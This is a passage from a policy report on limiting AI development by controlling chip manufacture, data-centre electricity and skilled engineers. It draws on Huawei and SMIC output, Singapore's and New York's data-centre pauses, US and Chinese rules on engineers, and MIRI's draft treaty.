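Huawei's earlier output is limited evidence of what Chinese factories can make, because some of it used foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. SemiAnalysis estimated the stockpile at over 2.9 million dies, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI describes a 2024 purchase of about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, which it calls a shell company.

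At two dies per chip, 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's combined shipments for 2024 and 2025 at about 1.3 million Ascend chips of all kinds. Treating those shipments as Chinese production would have badly overestimated SMIC's output.

The case is a problem for anyone who wants to control AI at the factory. TSMC is a single, well-known company in a friendly country, and it could count every wafer it made, but the alleged scheme worked because the customer named on the order was not the real buyer. Senator Pete Ricketts makes a similar complaint about equipment, arguing that Beijing uses front companies to get around rules aimed at particular entities (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). A ban on sales to all of China removes part of this problem, but a front company in a third country could still place an order.

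### Progress without EUV machines

SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. SMIC's next generation should increase that density by only about 20 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the lack of advanced lithography machines will keep SMIC from going beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade.

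Huawei has turned to packaging instead. It plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre in a partly stacked phone chip from 2026. Large AI chips are much harder to stack, because both dies have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone dies would work, but only about 1 per cent of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips.

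China can still buy most of the machines for bonding dies. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type, made about 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. The figures don't show who bought which machines, but they are consistent with the idea that controls on one technique push Chinese companies towards another.

### DeepSeek's traffic on the Ascend 950

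At the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips and said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial production traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens in a two-hour snapshot. The model typically took 277 milliseconds to produce the first token of its answer, then generated about 138 tokens a second.

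These are good speeds for users, but 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that 97.2 per cent of the input came from a cache of earlier results, leaving fewer than 3,000 new tokens to compute in an average request. "Substantial" is DeepSeek's own word, and two hours of data don't show what share of its users the Huawei chips serve.

Still, it is better evidence than the usual announcement that a model is compatible with a Chinese chip. When DeepSeek launched V4 in April, it warned that throughput would be limited until the Ascend 950 arrived later in the year, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to cut V4-Pro's prices once Huawei made more of the chips. The shortage of Ascend chips therefore limited how many people could use the model and kept its price higher.

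Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. In April, the South China Morning Post still described the leading Chinese models as dependent on American chips for training.

### What inspectors could count in a factory

An advanced chip plant is large, hard to move, and depends on outside companies for maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese plants to calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk. These companies should have a fairly good idea of which machines each plant has and how heavily it uses them. The MATCH Act's ban on servicing would make production harder, but it could also end this source of information.

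Inspectors with access could start a chip register at the factory, before anyone has had a chance to divert a chip:

1. They count the wafers that enter the advanced production line.
2. After testing, they count the good dies and watch the plant destroy the bad ones.
3. At the memory plants, they count the HBM stacks and record who receives them.
4. At the packaging plant, they check that the dies and stacks match the finished chips. Each chip goes into the register with a serial number and the name of its first buyer.

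Later owners would then report every move, as in MIRI's draft treaty. The TSMC case shows why the inspectors would also have to find out who was behind the first buyer.

Wafers are easy to count, but a manufacturer could misreport its yield. The 44,000 wafers above have room for about 6.2 million dies. If SMIC achieved a yield of 40 per cent but reported 35 per cent, it could hide about 300,000 good dies, enough for 150,000 chips or 77,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly the estimated capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Inspectors therefore have to see the test results themselves.

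Counting memory gives inspectors a second check. If the missing dies went into 950DTs with four HBM stacks each, somebody would also have to hide about 600,000 stacks. The check fails for the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's estimated output and probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones and laptops. Inspectors also wouldn't know how many old dies and stacks were already in warehouses when they started.

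A complete shutdown would be easier to verify than a quota. Ansari mentions a proposal to confirm a shutdown from a plant's electricity use. The same check probably wouldn't work for a quota, because a plant that makes Ascend dies likely uses about as much power as one that makes phone chips.

All of this requires China's consent. Export controls give the United States no right to enter SMIC's plants, so for now outsiders have to estimate output from capacity, equipment sales and teardowns. SemiAnalysis notes that Huawei is adding plants of its own, and that export controls do not cover all of them. A House amendment of June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) would at least have American agencies identify the key equipment and plants every year for five years. Ansari warns that manufacturing will eventually become too dispersed for hardware controls, and that the period in which they are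 practical is getting shorter.

### Delay against self-sufficiency

The case for controlling manufacture is that it limits both how many chips China can make and how good they are, and Huawei's designs are strong evidence that it does. Huawei designed half of its 2026 output around inferior memory and shrank its dies to suit SMIC's process. A company with free access to TSMC and SK Hynix would have had little reason to do either. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made Huawei's progress far harder, slower and more expensive but have not stopped it.

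The controls act slowly, however, because buyers can stockpile before they take effect. Chinese companies built up their 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months before the rule took effect, and the MATCH Act's 150 days would give plants time to stock up on spare parts. Controls on factories also don't affect chips that already exist. If Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is right, China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice what Huawei will add in 2026.

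Experts disagree about how much a servicing ban would achieve. ChinaTalk reports that some think the affected machines would stop working within a year, but it doubts this because most of the service engineers are Chinese and would still be in China after their employers left. Spare parts would be harder to replace, although Chinese companies make some of them, including the lasers for lithography machines.

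ASML argues that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking. Because 20 per cent of the company's sales are at stake, its opinion needs support from elsewhere, and two other sources provide some. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) says that American controls have accelerated China's push for self-sufficiency, and CSIS notes that Beijing has used them to justify large investments in domestic chip designers. But greater motivation doesn't make the tools easy to build, so the argument is fairly convincing for etching and deposition, where Chinese products are already close to good enough, and much weaker for lithography. ChinaTalk thinks that losing ASML's machines could stop advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

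The United States has tried to force allies to cooperate before and failed. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments ordered the work to continue, and Washington gave up within months. ChinaTalk considers the MATCH Act less provocative, since the United States has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years and the bill threatens particular companies' profits more than national security. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, however, says the bill raises serious questions for transatlantic relations.

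### A country that already has the weights

A moderate number of weak chips is enough to run an open-weight model. By the earlier estimate, running Kimi K3 for all of a large hosting company's traffic would take about 240,000 H100s. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 alone is more than three times that, but Ascends would probably do worse in practice because Huawei's software is less mature. If China had to rely on its own HBM, it could equip 240,000 chips this year, which would provide only half the required computing speed, though the 950PRs could take over part of the work by processing users' input.

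Training a model similar to K3 would also remain possible. The higher estimate for K3's training is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which one per cent of Huawei's 2026 chip output could perform in about two months at 40 per cent of full speed. DeepSeek's failed run suggests that 40 per cent would be hard to reach, but better software could solve that problem without any new factory.

A limit on manufacture matters most for the very largest projects. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has more computing power than all the Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026. With so few chips, Chinese developers have to choose between training new models and serving the ones they have. DeepSeek's move to the Ascend 950 makes that choice somewhat easier. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told Science and Technology Daily that moving inference to domestic chips could free high-end chips for developing the next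 frontier models.

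## Controlling electricity: Singapore's pause on new data centres

Chips need electricity for as long as they run, so a limit on electricity would apply to smuggled Blackwells and Chinese-made Ascends alike. It would also apply to chips already installed, which controls on exports and factories can't reach. Singapore's pause on approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 was a partial test of this idea, though it was not aimed at AI. During and after the pause, a large cluster of data centres grew up just across the border, in the Malaysian state of Johor.

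### What Singapore stopped, and how it reopened

In 2019 data centres used 7 per cent of Singapore's electricity, according to Fortune (2025). The trade ministry (MTI) explained the pause to parliament in its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). In five years the government had approved 14 data centres with 768 megawatts of IT capacity on state-owned industrial land, compared with 307 megawatts in the five years before. Concerned about electricity and water, it then stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped their development on existing state land.

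The pause did not affect projects that already had approval. Singapore had about 1,000 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), and 1,400 by May 2024, according to EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*. Most of the increase probably came from projects the government had approved before 2019.

Since July 2022 companies have had to compete for new capacity. EDB (2022), the country's Economic Development Board, set these conditions for the first round:

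- The whole site may use at most 1.3 times as much energy as its IT equipment, at full load.
- The building must earn the top grade in Singapore's green certification for data centres.
- The operator must use efficient servers and propose ways to cut or offset its carbon emissions.
- Applicants also had to show what the project would do for Singapore's economy and its position as a regional hub.

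The amounts were small. EDB (2023) awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators. According to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026), the second round, in August 2026, drew more than 20 proposals, and four companies got 50 megawatts each. They committed to run over half of their capacity on green energy. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in March that Singapore has no fixed ceiling on total capacity.

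### How much of Johor's growth the pause explains

Johor had 10 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021, according to The Star's *Johor data centres operating capacity can reach up to 5,000MW in 2029* (2025). By the first half of 2026 it had 1,110 megawatts in operation, 602 under construction and 2,486 planned, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

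Sources disagree on the figures in between. The Star gives 1,400 megawatts for 2024, but *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from AMRO, a research office that monitors Asian economies, counts 397 megawatts of existing capacity that year and another 899 megawatts of future supply. The larger figure probably includes unfinished projects. Counts of completed buildings also differ. The property firm JLL counted 850 megawatts in April 2026, in an article carried by the Malaysian electricity company TNB. That is about a quarter less than Business Today's figure.

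A rough estimate of what the pause displaced starts from Singapore's earlier rate of approvals:

768 ÷ 5 ≈ 154 megawatts a year

Three years at that rate come to about 460 megawatts. But the five years in MTI's answer overlap with the pause. If Singapore approved all 768 megawatts in the three years before the pause, the rate was 256 megawatts a year and the pause displaced about 770 megawatts. The table compares both totals with Johor's capacity, assuming that all the displaced capacity went there.

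| Johor's capacity | Megawatts | Share the pause could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Existing in 2024 | 397 | All of it |
| Operating in the first half of 2026 | 1,110 | 41–69% |
| Operating, under construction and planned | 4,198 | 11–18% |

These shares could be too high, because some companies would have gone to other countries or not built at all. They could also be too low, because Singapore's approvals had been growing fast and it kept rationing capacity after 2022. At 154 megawatts a year, it would have approved about 600 megawatts between mid-2022 and mid-2026, but it awarded only 280.

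Johor also had advantages unrelated to the pause. AMRO lists Malaysia's cheap electricity, ample water, low earthquake risk and closeness to Singapore's undersea cables, and its appeal as neutral ground for American and Chinese companies. Fulcrum's *Data Centres* calls the pause the "catalyst" for the boom but lists much the same other causes. Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, attributes the boom to demand for AI and a series of improvised Malaysian policies.

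The pause probably explains why the boom started in Johor and why it started when it did, but only a small part of its eventual size. Most of the capacity began operating after Singapore ended the pause, when demand for AI was growing everywhere.

### New York's pause of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first American state to pause large data centres statewide. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the state's environmental agency must withhold certain permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until another agency has studied their effects. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that Hochul expects this to take about a year, but that the order sets no deadline. Projects can still go ahead if the environmental agency had already accepted their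 applications as complete, or if they need only local permits.

Hochul's reasons were much like Singapore's. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes her as saying, "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," and reports that she also mentioned water and noise. The order cites requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025. It says ordinary customers should not pay for the grid upgrades.

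The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts for large data centres and separate electricity and water rates for them. As of 2 December, the bill had not yet reached the governor, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

Other places have mostly acted locally. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August most states had at least one city or county moving to pause construction, but governors and state lawmakers hesitated to follow New York. But legislators have become less welcoming. Bernard (2026) found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that 11 per cent of recent bills on data centres offered new or larger incentives, down from 32 per cent in the previous summer's review.

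### Rules about bills and water, and rules about AI

None of these governments was trying to limit what AI can do, and the details of their rules reflect that:

| Rule | What it restricts | Reasons | How it treats AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2019–22 | State land for data centres | Electricity, water, climate | Like any other computing |
| Singapore, since 2022 | New capacity, awarded by competition | Efficiency, clean energy, economic value | Attracting AI is a stated aim of the 2026 round |
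| New York, 2026 | Environmental permits from 50 megawatts | Electricity bills, grid, water, noise | Exempts research and the state's own AI consortium |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and chip clusters | Danger from superintelligence | AI is the target |

New York's threshold is also far too high for controlling AI. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and a site overhead of 1.4, a data centre just below 50 megawatts can run about 25,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 12 days and California's 10^26 in under four months. The bill's 20-megawatt threshold would allow 10,000 H100s. The 16 unregistered H100s that MIRI would allow use about 31 kilowatts, so New York's threshold is roughly 1,600 times as high.

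Efficiency conditions can work against a limit on AI because they encourage data centres to do more computing per megawatt. This helps a government that wants to protect its grid, but a treaty inspectorate would have to count the extra computing as growth.

### The argument for electricity

A large data centre's need for power is hard to hide. The site needs permits, a substation and either a grid connection or its own generators, so planners know about it years before the chips arrive. Utilities already have meters at the sites they supply, so nobody has to design new hardware, whereas Ansari thinks meters inside chips would take up to four years to develop. A government can also cut off the supply, but it can't withdraw model weights that people have already downloaded.

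Malaysia's experience shows why verification needs meter readings as well as paperwork. By December 2024, data centres there had applied for more than 11,000 megawatts, about 40 per cent of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. But EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity* reports that the government has revised its projections because actual use is much lower. An outsider who estimated the number of chips from declared capacity would have arrived at about twice as many as were running.

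Johor's water figures support the same conclusion. AMRO estimates that 100 megawatts of data centres need 4.2 million litres of water a day, so the 397 megawatts Johor had in 2024 should have needed almost 17 million. EdgeProp puts their actual use at 9 million. The dates don't match exactly and cooling systems differ, but the comparison is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on operators' statements.

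### Most of the electricity is not for AI

Electricity meter readings don't show whether a data centre is running a language model or storing a bank's records. A Fitch analyst quoted by The Edge Singapore estimates that AI accounts for about 30 per cent of data-centre demand and other cloud services for 70 per cent, and expects the proportions to reverse over time. A cap on all data centres would therefore mostly affect websites, payments and storage.

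A pause on new data centres might not even stop AI's electricity use from growing. If operators under a fixed cap raised AI's share of their power from 30 to 60 per cent, they would double the power available for AI without any new connections. Older buildings often lack the cooling for dense AI servers, which makes the switch slower and more expensive, but the pause gives owners a reason to refit them.

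A rule could apply only to AI data centres, but the regulator would then have to look inside the buildings, and avoiding that is the main advantage of controlling electricity. Parshall reports that the timing of changes in power use can help distinguish training from inference, but no utility bills its customers on that basis.

### Moving away and generating power on site

Johor, in Malaysia, is the obvious example of computing moving elsewhere. Even if the pause displaced only 460 megawatts, the lower estimate, that is enough to power about 230,000 H100s, which a company in Singapore can use over a short fibre link. The move also put the computing under a different government. Chai finds that once shared data centres are counted, Chinese workloads in Malaysia may rival or exceed American ones. Singapore's land policy did not cause that, but limiting Singapore's electricity would not have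 been an effective way to limit Chinese computing.

Moving within a country is easier still. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports that Virginia, the largest American data-centre market, had 11,275 megawatts in operation, so a pause there would matter far more than one in New York.

Moving has limits, however, because the next place can fill up too. Johor rejected about 30 per cent of data-centre applications between June and October 2024. The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025) reports that the boom had begun to slow because of the grid, water and American pressure over chips. If many governments tightened their rules at once, for whatever reasons, developers would find it harder to go elsewhere.

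A developer can also stay where it is and generate its own power. Colossus 2 has gas turbines that could supply about 900 megawatts, so a limit on grid connections alone would have done little to stop it. New York's order avoids part of this problem because it works through environmental permits, which gas turbines usually also need. On-site generation is a smaller problem for monitors than for regulators, because aerial photographs can show the turbines.

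### More computation from each watt

The amount of computing that a megawatt supports keeps rising. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had improved by about 40 per cent a year over the long run. The sites compared earlier suggest a somewhat slower recent rate for 16-bit calculations. An H100-equivalent takes 1.4 kilowatts with H100s and 0.85 kilowatts with the Blackwells at Colossus 2, so the Blackwells do 65 per cent more computing per watt. The two chips came out two to three years apart, which makes the gain roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. Switching to shorter number formats increases computing per watt further.

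If computing per watt rises by 40 per cent a year, a data centre that regularly replaces its chips could double its computing in two years on the same grid connection. To hold computing constant, a regulator would have to cut the site's power by 29 per cent every year, which would be hard to justify to the data centre's owner and lenders.

Better algorithms add to the problem by reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls to an eighth in two years. With the more efficient chips as well, a model that takes 100 megawatts to train today would then take about 6. A cap on electricity would go out of date even faster than a training-compute threshold, because more efficient chips allow more computation under the cap but not under the threshold.

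### Scarce power in America, scarce chips in China

An electricity limit would also affect the two leading countries differently. Developers in the United States who can buy chips often have to wait for power, as the queue in New York suggests, while China is short of chips. Huawei's 2026 output, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, would need 1.8 gigawatts at the 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent used at Horinger. China already has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds. Nvidia's output for the same year would need about 20 gigawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2. That is over a third of total data-centre capacity in the United States, although Nvidia sells many of its chips elsewhere.

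If a treaty allowed each country 10 gigawatts for AI servers, the United States could run about 12 million H100-equivalents using Blackwells. China could run 4.8 million at Horinger's efficiency, but on the earlier estimates it will have only about 2.8 million by the end of 2026. The limit would be well above what China could use, and the United States would still have more than four times as much computing. Neither government would have much reason to see that as fair, and the ratio would change with each generation of chips.

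Controls on chips have the opposite effect, because they restrict what China is short of, while American developers are left waiting for grid power. The US government has no control over China's electricity supply anyway.

### Evidence or limit

Electricity use is more useful as evidence of AI computing than as a way to limit it. A limit on electricity can slow data-centre construction in one place for a few years, which may be worthwhile if the aim is delay and neighbouring countries do the same. But it mostly restricts computing other than AI, and it becomes less effective each year unless the regulator keeps lowering it.

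Electricity readings are most useful as evidence alongside a count of chips. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s. With servers and networking, they draw about 14 megawatts, and the whole site draws 17 to 20. If the meter reads 30 megawatts, the building contains something the operator did not declare, and an inspector has a good reason to visit. A reading of 18 megawatts is consistent with the declaration but doesn't confirm it, since the operator could have replaced the H100s with Blackwells and have the equivalent of 16,000 H100s on the same power.

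The inspector also needs meter readings from every country where the operator has sites or rents chips. Reading every data-centre meter in Singapore would give the inspector no information about the servers in Johor.

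## Controlling skilled labour: American and Chinese limits on engineers

Sastry and colleagues rated talent below compute on all four properties they compared, and lowest on how easily a regulator can measure it. The United States and China have both tried to control it anyway. Since 2022 many Americans have needed a licence to help China make advanced chips, and in 2026 Beijing reportedly began requiring leading AI researchers at private companies to ask permission before travelling abroad.

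### The American rule on US persons

From 12 October 2022, the first chip controls required *US persons* to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The term covers American citizens, green-card holders, companies set up under American law and anyone in the United States.

The clause covers plants that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or working memory at 18 nanometres or below. "Support" means delivering equipment, parts, software or know-how to such a plant, arranging the delivery, or servicing items already there. The definition includes foreign goods that American export law would not otherwise cover. Before the clause, BIS could block exports of American machines but had no power to stop an American engineer from repairing a Japanese machine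 in Wuhan.

EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls* explains that the requirement applies only to certain plants, so Americans could still work at older Chinese factories. In October 2023 BIS also exempted individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. Among individuals, the rule has since mainly affected Americans employed by Chinese firms. A Taiwanese or South Korean engineer with the same skills and no American ties can take the same job without US permission.

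### The firms that lost staff

Companies reacted within days. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research started or prepared to pull employees out of YMTC, China's most advanced maker of memory chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that KLA, Lam and others withdrew dozens of support staff and paused upgrades to YMTC's machines.

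YMTC then asked its American employees in core technical posts to leave. It is unclear how many did, according to TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. Fudzilla quotes an unnamed senior engineer who said some of these employees had been key to the company's breakthroughs in flash memory.

Fortune (2022) reported that Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American employees to stop research work immediately, and that ASML told its staff in the United States to stop all contact with Chinese customers.

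AMEC, another Chinese toolmaker, shows how a company can adapt. Gerald Yin, a Silicon Valley veteran with American citizenship, founded it in 2004. After the rule came out, AMEC said on social media, but not through the stock exchange, that its research and production were normal, according to the South China Morning Post. Its list of "core technical personnel" later shrank from nine names to seven when two other Americans left it, but Shen reports that both remained employees.

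Yin changed nationality. AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed him as an American citizen, and its report for 2024 listed him as Chinese, according to Caixin Global (2026). The company gave no reason (Zhang, 2025), but the rule is an obvious possible reason. If it was the reason, the United States lost a citizen and its legal authority over him, while AMEC kept its founder and his expertise.

The rule's effect on Chinese chip production is hard to measure because BIS cut off American equipment in the same week and put YMTC on its trade blacklist that December. When a plant loses its machines, spare parts and service engineers together, the effect of losing the engineers can't be isolated. YMTC was disrupted but survived, and four years later members of Congress still thought it important enough to name in the MATCH Act.

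Some predictions at the time overstated the rule's effects. RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore, expected that the rule might end maintenance of extreme ultraviolet machines in China, but ASML had never delivered one there. The rule probably did the most harm where a few experienced people were fixing problems in a new process, and the least where a company had time to train replacements. It doesn't cover Americans who design language models, rather than chips, for a Chinese company.

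### China's written rules on leaving the country

China's limits instead keep its own people in the country, and some of these limits are in published law. The State Council (2026), China's cabinet, issued a regulation on 31 July that took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

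The article limits its other exit bans to three years but sets no limit on this one (Zhou, 2026, *China's new exit and entry regulation*). The authorities normally have to give the person written reasons, but they can withhold them if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. The internet regulator has said that the measures are not aimed at ordinary travellers (ABC News, 2026, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*).

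Under a second regulation, in force since 1 July, technology export limits expressly cover transfers made by sending technical staff abroad or arranging training across borders, according to Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026). A company that moves its engineers to Singapore could therefore need a licence even if it sends no files.

These rules could soon affect many more AI researchers. In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If Beijing adopts them, an engineer who passes on a training method without a licence could break export law and so fall under Article 4. An account affiliated with state television said the proposal would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps.

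### Travel curbs that China has not announced

The better-known restrictions come from news reports, not official announcements. Beijing reportedly advised AI executives in March 2025 against travelling to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that travel controls began at DeepSeek early in 2026 and that companies are asking senior researchers to hand over their passports.

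Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported that some AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any foreign trip. Its sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). According to Information Age, the sources did not say how widely the limits applied or to which jobs.

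Bloomberg reported on 28 September that some executives' spouses and children now needed permission to travel as well. A family that stays in China gives a traveller a strong reason to return. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relays that the requirement was not a complete travel ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction.

The most detailed case is that of Manus, a Singapore-based AI company with Chinese roots that Meta bought for $2 billion in 2025. Chinese officials summoned its co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. China blocked the purchase in April.

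The September regulation does not confirm the reported approval system. Article 4 applies to people who have broken a rule, but the researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek reportedly need permission even if they have not. Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun conclude that the regulation adds no general requirement for approval to leave (宋 and 管, 2026, *841 号令深度解读*). If the reports are right, the approval system therefore rests on other legal powers or on informal pressure. Several outlets have repeated the reports, but nearly all of their stories trace back to Bloomberg and should not count as separate confirmation.

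The curbs may also backfire. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) reports Bloomberg's view that they could make ambitious researchers choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they are important enough to restrict.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Neither country's limits would matter much if the other could train all the researchers it needs. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines this possibility by tracing the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose histories could be established, more than half had never left China to study or work. Only 24 per cent had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there.

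An update from the Hoover Institution in June 2026 covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, or 53.5 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent a year earlier. The other 85 could change the picture somewhat:

145 ÷ 356 ≈ 41 per cent

(145 + 85) ÷ 356 ≈ 65 per cent

The first figure assumes that all the untraced authors had worked abroad, and the second that none had. Even at the bottom of that range, DeepSeek had a large group of researchers whom American visa or employment rules could never have affected.

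Foreign experience was more common among DeepSeek's leading researchers. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with any American affiliation averaged 4,108 citations, while the median for the whole pool was 681. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a few heavily cited researchers can raise an average but hardly move a median. It still suggests that time in the United States was more important for DeepSeek's leading researchers than for the rest.

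Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China, and longer stays in the United States did not make people more likely to remain there. Most returned without compulsion, which weakens the case for Chinese exit controls, though this may not reassure a government worried about losing its best thirty engineers.

The data cover only authors who have published with DeepSeek, which may hire more graduates of Chinese universities than its competitors do. They therefore do not measure all migration between the two countries, or show that foreign recruitment no longer matters to the United States. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that democracies should keep researchers through better funding rather than by copying China's controls, but this would not affect researchers who never leave China.

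### What a monitor can check about people

Suppose a treaty barred a country from moving its best engineers into a secret project. Inspectors could collect a good deal of evidence about those people:

| Fact | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Payrolls, company filings, online profiles | What the employee works on |
| Travel | Border records, passports | What the traveller discusses, or sends online without travelling |
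| Publications | Lists of authors | Unpublished work, and who contributed what |
| Visas | Applications and work permits | Whether the stated job is the real one |

AMEC's two engineers illustrate the gap between the first column and the last. A regulatory filing proves that they lost a title and kept their jobs, but it doesn't show whether their work changed. Expert work is harder to verify than chip use because an inspector can calculate the most work a chip could have done in a week, while an expert can advise three teams in that time and leave no record.

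China can check its own border records, but a foreign inspector would depend on what Beijing chose to hand over. Outsiders might first learn of a restriction when a speaker doesn't turn up at a conference. If a group of well-known authors stopped publishing at once, that would be a useful lead, though they might have left for another field, such as finance. Interviews and whistleblowers can help explain such a change, but nobody can inspect what a person knows.

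### Banning research that makes training cheaper

MIRI's draft treaty would go beyond controlling who works where by banning some research, including work on making training more efficient, because better algorithms would otherwise soon undermine the cap on training compute. At the rate of algorithmic progress Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that now takes ten times the compute allowed by the cap could be reached within it in a little over two years.

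How necessary the ban is depends on where efficiency gains come from. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important gains help more as training runs grow. If researchers need big runs to notice such gains, the cap itself would slow their discovery and a ban would add less. But the transformer, the study's main example, is evidence against this. The larger model in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, less than a four-hundredth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold. Researchers could make a discovery of that kind on a few unregistered chips in a university office, and only a ban on the research itself would cover it.

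Such a ban would also hurt hospitals, small universities and safety researchers, who benefit from cheaper training, and it would lose the electricity savings. Work on efficiency overlaps with optimisation, statistics and chip design, so officials would have to decide which theorems and experiments to allow, often before anyone knew their uses. If they banned useful work by mistake, the error would be hard to notice because the results would never appear.

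It would also face constitutional objections in the United States. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued the government in the 1990s over export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption software, and a federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech. A government could argue that AI is more dangerous than encryption, but it would still have to explain to people who doubt that superintelligence is near why a published equation is dangerous enough to suppress.

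Enforcing a ban would weaken the evidence that monitors rely on. Researchers now put their names and methods in public papers, which made the Hoover studies possible. A ban would stop publication before it stopped the research, and it might not stop the research at all.

### The science centres for Soviet weapons researchers

Governments have once before tried to keep a large group of experts away from dangerous work by paying them to do civilian work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists had little or no income, and Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994, and a second centre followed in Kyiv. The centres paid former weapons scientists for civilian research, usually at the institutes where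 they already worked.

Some evidence suggests that this helped. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and scientists with Western grants were less willing. However, the question was hypothetical, so the scientists might have acted differently if offered a job, and grants may have gone to people who already preferred to work with the West.

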